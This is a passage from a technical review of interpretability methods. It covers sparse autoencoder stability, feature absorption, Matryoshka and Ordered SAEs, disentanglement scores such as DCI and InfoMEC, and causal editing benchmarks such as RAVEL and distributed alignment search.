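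They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the overlap was usually almost zero and never more than 15%.

Some features disappeared as the SAE grew, then came back at larger sizes. With 512 latents, the SAE's latent for the initial letter "a" responded to 96% of the test items beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, this fell to 24% because a separate latent responded to most of the "ab" items instead. With 131,072 latents, it was 95%. The dip vanished when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so a tight limit on active latents seems to have caused the splitting.

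These results do not refute Dorrell's argument. An L1 penalty applies to every active latent, while a TopK SAE can use up to $k$ latents without penalty, so it benefits less from merging "blue" and "square". Also, even 131,072 latents are far fewer than the number of directions in the data. The proof by Peng and colleagues guarantees less recovery than their experiments found. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. They also have not yet tested the theory on language model activations, which most SAE research tries to interpret.

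### Useful descriptions or the model's own units

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. On this view, two dictionaries can both be correct, just as a map of a country's counties and a map of its river basins can both be correct. Someone looking for texts about legal disclaimers needs a latent that responds to them, and it matters little whether another seed would produce it.

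Nelson and colleagues reply that this is not enough for understanding how the model works. If there is one true mechanism, two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms cannot both be right. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a bare minimum for claims about how the model works. Peng and colleagues go further, arguing that atomic features may exist and that larger SAEs could find more of them.

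The high rate of agreement among stable latents would be hard to explain if each dictionary divided the same space arbitrarily. The test on a random GPT-2 is further evidence against this, since very few latents recurred when the network had learned nothing. But the method can also cause recurrence. An L1 penalty favours a latent for "blue square" whenever the two features often occur together, so every seed might produce that latent even if the network always handled colour and shape separately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the L1 dictionaries were the most stable across seeds, yet Dorrell predicts that this penalty leads to endless splitting as dictionaries grow. Showing that a latent is one of the model's own units therefore also requires evidence that later layers use its direction.

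## Ordering features by importance

Two training runs of an ordinary SAE can number the same features differently. Some training methods rank the latents so that the first few carry as much information as possible. Latent 5 in one run should then correspond roughly to latent 5 in the next, though people still have to work out what each latent responds to.

### From principal components to nested dropout

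Principal component analysis ranks its perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them. If points in a plane have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between the two, the first principal axis is horizontal and the second is vertical.

A linear autoencoder with two latents doesn't find these axes. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane reconstruct every point exactly, so the loss is zero for every rotation.

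Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, changed the training procedure to remove this ambiguity. For each training example, their method draws a random position $b$, sets every latent after position $b$ to zero, and reconstructs the input from the latents that remain. If the first latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal, keeping only that latent leaves an average squared error of

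$$9\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta.$$

With only the first latent kept, the error is 1 if its direction is horizontal, 5 if it is at 45 degrees and 9 if it is vertical. Keeping both latents gives no error at any angle. If there is any chance of cutting the code after the first latent, the average loss is lowest when that latent is horizontal. The second latent then has to encode the vertical part. Swapping the two would raise the error with one latent from 1 to 9, so their order is no longer arbitrary either.

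Rippel and colleagues proved the general result for a linear decoder whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The best solution is the principal axes in order of variance, provided that every cut-off has some chance of occurring. (If two variances are equal, as with the round dot that can move sideways or upwards, the order and direction of those two axes are not determined.) The proof depends on the fact that principal components minimise the error at every cut-off simultaneously. For example, the best single direction is the first axis, and the best pair of directions includes it.

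Deep networks have no such guarantee, but Bekasov (2020) notes in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* that the learned order has proved useful for search and compression. For example, a search program can compare the first few entries of two codes and read further only if they match.

Later latents are hard to train because most cuts remove them. In one of Rippel and colleagues' models with 100 latents, the chance of a cut after position 50 was about 0.5%, and the chance of keeping all 100 was about 0.003%. They address this with unit sweeping, which freezes each early latent once it stops changing so that training can concentrate on the later ones. The experimenter also has to choose the probability of a cut at each position. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, object that this fixes the features' importance in advance, and they propose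 learning the probabilities instead.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers introduced ordering to SAEs mainly to counter feature splitting and absorption, which both get worse as dictionaries grow. In both, a general latent such as "dog" can give way to latents for particular breeds. Splitting might, for example, replace a latent for punctuation marks with separate ones for full stops, commas and question marks.

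In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to words such as "she" and "girl" and to names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to that name instead. Anyone using the general latent to find references to girls and women would miss every "Lily" without any warning.

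Sparsity encourages both problems for the same reason that it encourages a latent for "red triangle". Suppose the activations for "Lily" are the sum of a direction for female words and a perpendicular direction for this name, each of length 1. A single combined latent can then replace two active ones, as long as the latent for female words stays off for "Lily".

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues' solution is named after Russian nesting dolls. They arrange the latents in a list and choose several prefix lengths. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents, and the loss adds up the errors:

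$$\sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat x_{1:m}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the main experiments, the prefix lengths in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full 65,536.

The "Lily" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the short prefix contains only the latent for female words, and the full dictionary also contains the one for "Lily". If the "Lily" latent has absorbed the general feature, the short prefix reconstructs nothing on this word and has a squared error of 2. If the general latent stays active, the short prefix misses only what is specific to the name and has an error of 1. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so the total loss is lower without absorption. But keeping the general latent active uses up one of the limited number of latents that can be active at once.

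The team first tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which specific features occurred only alongside general ones. An ordinary SAE's general latents switched off when a more specific latent was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on.

A test on the language model Gemma-2-2B used the first letters of words as general features. It measured how often the latents for a letter failed to activate on words that begin with it because latents for particular words activated instead. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the information over three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

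Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of SAE in *SAEBench* and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures when 40 to 200 latents were active. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and were often no better than the others with more than 200 active latents. Their advantage on one test of separating concepts also disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Two of the developers of Matryoshka SAEs also worked on this benchmark, so it is not fully independent evidence.

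### Reducing absorption without a ranking

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate comparison and a method that leaves the order of the latents arbitrary. It attributes absorption to penalties computed on one input at a time. Suppose the latent for female words has an activation of 1 on each of 100 tokens, and 4 of those tokens are "Lily", which also activates its own latent at 1. The total activation is 104. If the "Lily" latent absorbs the general feature, the total falls to $96 + 4\times1.41 \approx 101.7$, so absorption lowers the L1 penalty.

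C2R instead takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations across a batch. With separate features, the two latents together score $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{4}=12$. With absorption, they score $\sqrt{96}+\sqrt{8}\approx12.6$, so the preference reverses. C2R multiplies this score by the squared cosine between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's, which spares unrelated latents. The reversal isn't guaranteed for every pair of features, but the condition for it held in 88.1% of the absorption cases the team checked.

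The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B with 100 active latents. OrtSAE, another alternative, penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. "Output preserved" is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as deleting them. The last column shows how well removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

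| Method | Absorption | Output preserved | Average similarity to nearest latent | Cue removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.035 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.117 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

Matryoshka had the lowest absorption in five of Jin and colleagues' six comparisons across different models, layers and training data, although they write that C2R consistently does best. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had a rate below 1%. C2R's latents overlap less, and it preserves the model's output slightly better, though Matryoshka's disadvantage in preserving output disappeared at a later layer of Gemma. A researcher who mainly wants general features without exceptions has good reason to choose Matryoshka, but C2R shows that most of the reduction in absorption is possible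 without ranking the latents.

### A rank for every latent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents only coarsely. Swapping two of its first 2,048 latents leaves the same latents in every prefix, so the loss does not change. More prefixes would give a finer order. When Bussmann and colleagues used ten instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions much less well.

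Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, went all the way and made every latent the end of a prefix. The loss of their Ordered SAE is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} p(\ell)\,\big\|X-D\,\Lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{Top}_m(Z)\big\|^2.$$

$X$ contains the activations for all inputs, $Z$ contains the latents' readings, and $D$ contains the directions of the $K$ latents. $\mathrm{Top}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest readings on each input, $\Lambda_\ell$ sets every latent after position $\ell$ to zero, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on the prefix of length $\ell$. This is nested dropout applied to a TopK SAE.

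The team evaluated it with two scores, both of which begin by pairing the latents of two dictionaries. Stability is the average cosine similarity between partners. Orderedness is the rank correlation between their positions. If latent $j$ in one dictionary has its partner at position $\mu(j)$ in the other, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j (j-\mu(j))^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

A score of 1 means identical order, and unrelated orders score about 0. If two dictionaries have four latents and only the first two are swapped, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the score is 0.8. The two scores are independent in principle, since dictionaries can contain the same directions in different orders.

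### The recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem. It assumes that a true dictionary generated the data, that this dictionary meets the spark condition, and that no activation is negative. According to the theorem, any Ordered SAE with the lowest possible loss has exactly the true directions, ordered from the most frequent feature to the least frequent. The proof has a gap in each of its two main steps.

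The first step is the claim that any solution that minimises the average loss over prefixes also minimises the loss of the full code. This is true for principal components, because one solution is best at every prefix length. Sparse features do not have this property. For example, suppose two true directions of length 1 are 30 degrees apart, with one active on half of the inputs and the other active on the rest. There are two latents, only one can be active at a time, and both prefixes have equal weight.

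- The correct dictionary has no error when both latents are available. When only the first is, the inputs along the second direction have an error of 1. The average loss is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1 = 0.25$.
- An alternative dictionary places the first latent halfway between the true directions, 15 degrees from each, and uses it for every input. The error is $\sin^2 15^\circ\approx0.07$ for both prefixes, so the average loss is also 0.07.

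The second dictionary has the lowest possible loss, yet it contains a blend of the two features and an unused latent whose direction is arbitrary. Its full code has an error that the correct dictionary would avoid. The proof rules out unused latents because removing one would supposedly lower the loss, but removing this one would leave the loss unchanged. For latents that are in use, the proof assumes that adjusting the last one can always reduce the remaining error. This assumption fails if the error occurs only on inputs where the last latent is inactive.

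The effect depends on the prefix weights. In this example, the correct dictionary has the lower loss if the short prefix has less than about 13% of the weight. But a long dictionary has many late latents that most prefixes leave out. If the first latent's direction has a cosine of $c$ with an input of length 1, using it for that input leaves a squared error of $1-c^2$. This gives a lower loss than using the input's own latent if $1-c^2$ is smaller than the total weight of the prefixes that exclude that latent. If those prefixes have 99% of the weight, a cosine just above 0.1 is enough. Using an early latent in place of a late one can therefore lower the loss even when their directions overlap only slightly.

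The second step of the proof is that the learned features must be ordered by frequency because the true features were numbered that way, but the loss contains no term for frequency. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together. One is active on 60% of inputs at size 1, and the other on 40% at size 3. The short prefix has an average error of $0.4\times3^2=3.6$ if the frequent feature comes first and $0.6\times1^2=0.6$ if the rarer one does, so the rarer feature should come first.

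Importance here depends on a feature's frequency multiplied by its average squared size when active, which is much closer to explained variance than frequency alone. Ordering by this product gives the same result as ordering by frequency if all features have similar sizes when active. They did in Wang and colleagues' artificial data, so their experiments could not distinguish the two orders.

### What Ordered SAEs achieved

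The method could still work in practice despite the theorem's problems. In the main artificial test, Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more frequent than others. The table gives averages over ten seeds. "Fixed" and "random" refer to how the prefixes were chosen for the Matryoshka SAEs.

| Model | Stability between seeds | Similarity to true features | Order agreement with true features | Reconstruction error |
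|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.0073 |

The Ordered SAE did best on every measure, but the plain SAE's reconstruction error in the last column is suspicious. It was more than three times as high as that of a model with an additional goal, even though the plain SAE was trained only to reconstruct the data. This suggests that the plain SAE had not trained well, which may also explain part of the gap in the other columns. Wang and colleagues were surprised too, and ran a second test with 32 features in 16 dimensions. In that test, the Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had a similarity of about 0.9 to the true features when the features had similar frequencies. The Ordered SAE still had the best order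 agreement, at about 0.5, but its reconstruction error was higher. The team had also matched the prefix weights to the true frequencies, which nobody knows for a real model.

The results on Gemma-2 2B were mixed. With 4,096 latents and nine seeds, order agreement between runs reached almost 0.8 for Ordered SAEs, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes. The first 128 latents formed a single group in those Matryoshka SAEs, and order agreement within that group was close to zero, as expected.

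Ordered SAEs were, however, less stable overall than either kind of Matryoshka SAE. They were more stable only among the earlier latents. Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes overtook them somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and at about 128 on the smaller Pythia-70M. This pattern is not surprising, since late latents get little training signal and can lose inputs to early ones. Wang and colleagues did not use unit sweeping on the language models, so it is unclear how much it would have helped.

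Agreement on the order can also come from shared initial weights. When two Ordered SAEs started with the same random weights but were trained on different text datasets, their order agreement was close to 1. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the later latents hardly changed during training, and their comparisons with the untrained SAEs support that explanation. The score of almost 0.8 on Gemma is better evidence because those runs used different seeds.

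### What a rank means

A latent's rank indicates roughly how much it helps to reconstruct the training data, given the latents before it. The rank is useful for deciding which latents to examine first, or for shrinking a large dictionary without retraining. But it doesn't identify the feature, so the seventh latent could respond to punctuation, French or something unrecognisable. Early latents are often general because general features tend to occur more often, but a specific feature can also rank early if its activations are large enough.

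A feature's rank also depends on both the dictionary and its training data. In the example with sizes 1 and 3, the stronger feature comes first when it is active on 40% of inputs. If it were active on only 5% and the other feature on 95%, their contributions would be 0.45 and 0.95, and their order would reverse even though the language model and the two directions were unchanged. On Pythia-70M, order agreement and stability were both about 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the two SAEs were trained on different text datasets than when they were trained on the same one.

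The ranking is also based on an average over the training data, so a latent's rank is weak evidence of its importance on any single input. A latent for legal disclaimers may rank near the end of the list and still be the most active one on a disclaimer. The rank doesn't measure causal effect either, because the loss includes errors in the activations whether or not later layers use them.

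## Measuring disentanglement when features have no order

A latent's rank doesn't show whether it encodes one factor of variation or a mixture of several. To find out, researchers compare the latents with the known factors of a dataset, usually one of synthetic images. Most scores for this comparison come from research on VAEs with about ten latents and can give odd results for dictionaries and slots.

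### From a probe to three scores

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced the DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train one probe per factor to predict its value from all the latents. $R_{ij}$ measures how much the probe relies on latent $i$ to predict factor $j$, not the latent's causal effect in the network. It is the size of the latent's weight in a linear probe, or the share of splits that use the latent in a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

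Disentanglement is high if each latent matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor depends on only one latent:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i q_{ij}\log_L q_{ij}.$$

$K$ is the number of factors and $L$ is the number of latents. $p_{ij}$ is $R_{ij}$ as a share of latent $i$'s total, and $q_{ij}$ is $R_{ij}$ as a share of factor $j$'s total. The overall disentanglement score weights each latent by its share of total importance, so a dead latent has almost no effect on the score. Overall completeness is the average of the factors' completeness scores. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error, so lower is better.

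Here is an invented matrix for two latents and two factors.

| Latent | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Latent 1 matters only for colour, so it scores 1 for disentanglement. Latent 2 has importance shares of 1/11 for colour and 10/11 for position, so it scores 0.56. Overall disentanglement is $0.45\times1+0.55\times0.56=0.76$. Position depends only on latent 2, so it scores 1 for completeness. Colour scores 0.53, so average completeness is 0.77.

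Splitting latent 1 into one latent for warm colours and one for cool colours, each with an importance of 0.45 for colour, leaves disentanglement at 0.76, because both still matter only for colour. But colour's importance is now divided among three latents in shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so colour's completeness falls to 0.14 and average completeness falls to 0.57.

The choice of probe strongly affects the scores. On pictures of a teapot with five known factors, Eastwood and Williams gave an ordinary VAE a disentanglement score of 0.67 with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest. They also point out that a single latent with an ordinary Gaussian prior cannot accurately represent an angle, because angles lie on a circle. Several of their latents resembled the sine or cosine of the teapot's rotation, so a factor can score low on completeness because it is circular.

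A disentanglement score can also be high when the code is missing information. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested scores on hand-built codes, so poor training could not explain the results. Disentanglement stayed perfect when the code dropped nine of ten factors, which is why the score needs to be read alongside informativeness. Dead latents can also cause problems in practice, despite the weighting. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that dead latents produced infinite DCI values in several runs.

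### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC to fix several faults in earlier scores. It measures modularity, explicitness and compactness, which correspond roughly to disentanglement, informativeness and completeness. Let $N_{ij}$ be the share of the uncertainty about factor $j$ that latent $i$ removes on its own. The modularity score is

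$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\bar r - 1/K}{1-1/K}, \qquad \bar r = \text{average over latents of } \frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}.$$

The compactness score, InfoC, swaps the roles of latents and factors. The explicitness score, InfoE, measures how much of the uncertainty about each factor a linear probe on all the latents can remove.

DCI's importances depend heavily on settings such as the depth of the decision trees, and fitting the trees to all latents together is slow for large codes. InfoM and InfoC need no probe, because they compare one latent with one factor at a time. Some earlier scores used only the gap between the two largest entries. If one latent has entries of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0 for four factors, and another has 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the gap is 0.1 for both, although the second latent is much more mixed. The second contributes only 0.06 to InfoM, compared with 0.41 for the first.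 Earlier scores also depended on how continuous latents were binned before measuring information. Hsu and colleagues instead estimate the information from distances between neighbouring data points.

Comparing latents one at a time can miss factors that depend on a combination of latents. If a factor depends on whether two latents have the same sign, each latent alone may give no information about it. InfoM also counts every active latent equally, so a dictionary with thousands of latents unrelated to the labelled factors could get a score that mostly reflects estimation noise.

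In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, InfoMEC and DCI mostly ranked models similarly for modularity (a rank correlation of 0.80), but less similarly for compactness (0.59). *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) used InfoMEC and found that plain autoencoders followed by independent component analysis, a linear method for separating independent signals, beat specialised disentanglement models most of the time.

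### Whether a large dictionary should lose points

Hsu and colleagues note that perfect modularity and perfect compactness are incompatible when active latents outnumber factors. With three active latents and two factors, if each latent encodes exactly one factor, at least two latents must encode the same one, so compactness is imperfect. A dictionary with thousands of latents and a handful of labelled factors is an extreme case.

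How many points a dictionary loses depends on the score. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of ten hues, and all ten are equally informative about colour. The table gives colour's score for compactness or completeness. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference in mutual information with a factor between the two latents most informative about it.

| Score for colour | 20 latents in total | 16,384 latents in total |
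|---|---|---|
| DCI completeness | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| InfoC | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MIG | 0 | 0 |

DCI computes completeness using a logarithm whose base is the number of latents, so the same spread of colour over ten latents gets a higher score in a large SAE than in a small VAE. Comparing the two models' completeness scores is therefore misleading.

MIG and DCI can rank the same models very differently. In *From Core to Detail* (2026), models trained on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered rooms, spread each hue evenly over two latents. These models all scored lower on MIG than three VAEs, but one of the models that split hue had the highest DCI score of any model, 0.52 compared with 0.42 for a strong VAE. Two latents may be a sensible way to represent hue, because it is circular, like the teapot's angle.

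Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found the same pattern in SAEs for language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy), then used *DCI-ES* (2022) to score SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. DCI-ES extends DCI by also measuring how powerful a probe must be to extract the factors. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept almost perfectly, but completeness was low. Probes generally kept improving until they had about ten latents per concept.

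Low completeness alone is not a good reason to reject a dictionary, because the score depends on the choice of factors. A latent for red is an incomplete representation of colour but a complete representation of whether something is red. The ten hue latents may also be easier to read than one latent whose value runs from red to violet, although anyone who wants to find or change everything related to colour has to identify all ten. Completeness also can't distinguish this harmless kind of splitting from absorption, where a general latent unexpectedly fails on particular cases such as "Lily". Reporting completeness alongside a separate disentanglement score is therefore more useful than relying on MIG alone, which measures only compactness.

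Large dictionaries can also score higher by chance. Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a latent that correlates strongly with it. Joshi and colleagues found that for random latents this score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln L/n}$, where $L$ is the number of latents and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.07 for 10 latents and 0.14 for 16,384, even though the latents contain no information about the factors.

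### Renumbering latents and reordering slots

The arbitrary order of a dictionary does not affect any of these scores. Renumbering the latents in the same way for every input only reorders the rows of the importance matrix, so the entropies, sums and maxima stay the same.

Disentanglement scores can fall when slots change order from one input to the next. Suppose every picture has a circle and a square with independent colours, and two slots each encode one object's colour perfectly. If the slots come out in random order, slot 1 has the circle's colour in half of the pictures and the square's in the other half. The best linear prediction of the circle's colour is the average of the two slots, which explains half of the variance. Both slots are equally important for both objects, so every entry in the importance matrix is 0.5, and disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Putting the circle's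 slot first in every picture raises both scores to 1 without changing the information in the slots.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) notes this complication in its tests on images. Its score measures how well the best slot predicts an object, minus how well the second-best slot does, so it is high only if each object's information is in a single slot.

### A probe that reorders the slots

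*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) adapted DCI to slots by fitting the slot order along with the probe. The procedure first fits the probe to the slots in their original order. Then, for each picture, it tries every order and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error. It refits the probe to the reordered slots and repeats. In the example with the circle and square, the first fit might by chance rely slightly more on slot 1 for the circle. Reordering then puts the circle's slot first in every picture, and the next fit is perfect.

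Real slots are harder to align. In a test on pictures of several flat shapes, 62% of the chosen orders exactly matched those obtained by comparing masks, against 0.83% expected by chance. Imperfect alignment could lower a model's score even if its slots are well separated. Trying every order also quickly becomes impractical as the number of slots grows, since five slots have 120 possible orders and eleven have about 40 million.

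Once the slots are aligned, Dang-Nhu adds up the importance matrix in two ways. The object-level score combines all the entries within a slot and all properties of an object, so it measures whether each slot encodes one object. The property-level score combines the same entry across slots and the same property across objects, so it measures whether each entry has one role. If colour is the first entry in one slot and the second entry in another, each slot can still encode exactly one object, but the property-level score will be low.

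The table shows disentanglement scores, in per cent, on the pictures of flat shapes. Each cell gives the result with a penalty that encourages disentanglement, then the result without it. The mask score measures how well the model's masks match the true objects.

| Model | Object level | Property level | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS | 90, 64 | 72, 65 | 85, 96 |
| IODINE | 70, 35 | 37, 17 | 80, 75 |
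| MONet, decoder's masks | 75, 69 | 59, 35 | 80, 91 |
| MONet, attention masks | 52, 60 | 39, 29 | 95, 98 |

MONet with attention masks had the highest mask score but one of the lowest object-level scores, so good masks did not guarantee well-separated slots. Dang-Nhu's explanation is that this version reconstructs the picture with masks from a separate attention network, so the slots do not need to encode outlines accurately.

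Removing the penalty usually improved the masks but made the slots less disentangled. Dang-Nhu calls the effect on disentanglement consistent, but the object-level score of MONet with attention masks rose from 52 to 60 without the penalty. He suspects that Slot Attention suffers from lacking such a penalty, though he did not test this.

On more realistic 3D scenes, models with the penalty scored only 46 to 50% at the object level. Dang-Nhu considers these scores decent because the logarithm pushes scores towards zero. For comparison, he says an object spread evenly over two of six slots would score 57%, but the correct figure is $1-\log_6 2$, or 61%. A score of 50% corresponds to an even spread over about 2.4 slots, so separation was fairly weak, unless poor alignment lowered the scores.

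### VAE latents and SAEs on the same pictures

Few experiments seem to use both a VAE and an SAE on data with known factors. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) trained a VAE with ten latents on dSprites and Shapes3D. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to the activations inside the VAE's encoder, and a much smaller SAE to the VAE's latents. After first training the models separately, they trained them all together for 50 epochs while reducing the number of active SAE latents from 500 to 50.

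Roy and colleagues called an SAE latent dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and specialised if its mutual information with any one factor was above 0.5. With TopK, the share of dead latents rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D. With an L1 penalty, the shares were 41.7% and 90.6%. Training for another 100 epochs revived almost none of the latents on dSprites and about 3% of the dictionary on Shapes3D. MIG and reconstruction error changed little. Roy and colleagues conclude that sparsity inevitably causes interpretability to collapse, and that scores such as MIG fail to detect the collapse.

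The increase in dead latents under TopK is large and similar across the three seeds, although the study has no comparison run that kept 500 latents active. The broader conclusions are much weaker. MIG measures the VAE's ten latents, while the dead latents are in the SAE. The VAE's decoder generates images from the VAE's own latents, so many SAE latents could die without affecting MIG or the images. The experiment also doesn't show which format separates the factors better, because it never applies the same score to both codes. With the L1 penalty on dSprites, MIG averaged 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.248, so even its stability is uncertain.

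Dead latents don't necessarily mean lost features either. Shapes3D has 57 factor values in total (ten for each of three hues, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations). With 90.6% of its latents dead, the SAE still had about 770 left. Those latents may not represent the values well, but the death rate alone doesn't show that the SAE had too few live latents.

The counts of specialised latents would be better evidence, but they are inconsistent. For dSprites with 50 active latents, one table gives 1,188 and another gives 328. The second table also gives 1,188, but for 500 active latents. The results of the extra training start from 1,188, which suggests that this is the correct count for 50 active latents. If so, the count on dSprites did not fall as the SAE became sparser.

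Roy and colleagues also claim that more complex data make the collapse worse. More latents did die on Shapes3D than on the simpler dSprites, but two datasets that differ in several ways aren't enough to establish a general trend. A further table, apparently from after the extra training, lists slightly more specialised latents for Shapes3D (592) than for dSprites (555). The L1 results on Shapes3D add little support, because about 90% of the latents were already dead before the penalty began to increase.

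## Reading and editing language models with each kind of feature

A high disentanglement score does not show that the network uses the latents. To test that, researchers change a feature inside a running network and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Each city in it, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A successful edit of Paris's country would change a language model's output for the country from "France" to "Japan" but leave its output for the language as "French".

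The edit is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record its activations. They then run it on a base prompt about Paris. At the last token of the city's name, in one layer, they replace the country feature's value with the one recorded for Tokyo and let the model finish. Because the new value comes from a real input, the feature can actually take it, which is not guaranteed for zero or an arbitrary number.

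RAVEL has two scores for an attribute $A$. Let $A_b$ be its value for the base entity (France) and $A_s$ its value for the source entity (Japan). After an edit to the feature for $A$,

$$\text{Cause}(A)=\Pr[\text{answer about }A = A_s],$$

$$\text{Isolation}(A)=\text{average over } B\neq A \text{ of } \Pr[\text{answer about }B = B_b].$$

The overall score is the mean of the Cause and Isolation scores. An edit that did nothing would score near 0% on Cause and near 100% on Isolation, or about 50% overall. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also get about 50%, so only higher scores are evidence that a method has separated the attributes.

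A perfect score on the benchmark may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, yet the benchmark rewards a model that places Paris in both Japan and Europe. If the network infers the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable, and all five of their supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude.

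### Learning a subspace from labelled edits

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, uses labels to find the directions that carry an attribute. An invented example shows why it looks for directions rather than single neurons. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the country lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the language along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Paris has a country value of 2 and a language value of 1, so its activations are (2, 1). Tokyo has values of −1 and 3, so its activations are (1.8, −2.6).

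Copying Tokyo's second neuron into Paris gives (2, −2.6). The country value is then −0.88, close to Tokyo's, but the language value has jumped from 1 to 3.16. DAS instead swaps the component along the country direction, which gives (0.2, −1.4). Both neurons have changed, but the country value is exactly −1 and the language value is still 1. In general, if $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and the rows of $W$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited activations are

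$$h' = h_b + W^\top W\,(h_s-h_b).$$

DAS starts training from random directions. Each pair of prompts is labelled with the answer the model should produce after the swap. DAS performs the swap, compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts $W$ to reduce the error, without changing the model's weights. The original method trains only on edits that should change the answer. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also penalises changes to the other attributes.

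The tested subspaces had from 32 to 2,048 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, and sizes of 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes. The "country feature" can therefore be a block of several hundred numbers. This block has the same role for every city, so DAS in effect finds a fixed slot inside an ordinary trained network, whereas concept bottlenecks and Steerling have labelled dimensions by design.

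Someone also has to choose the layer and token where DAS searches. *PLOT* (2026) tries to automate this choice by matching a set of variables to many candidate sites at once.

### Picking latents from a dictionary

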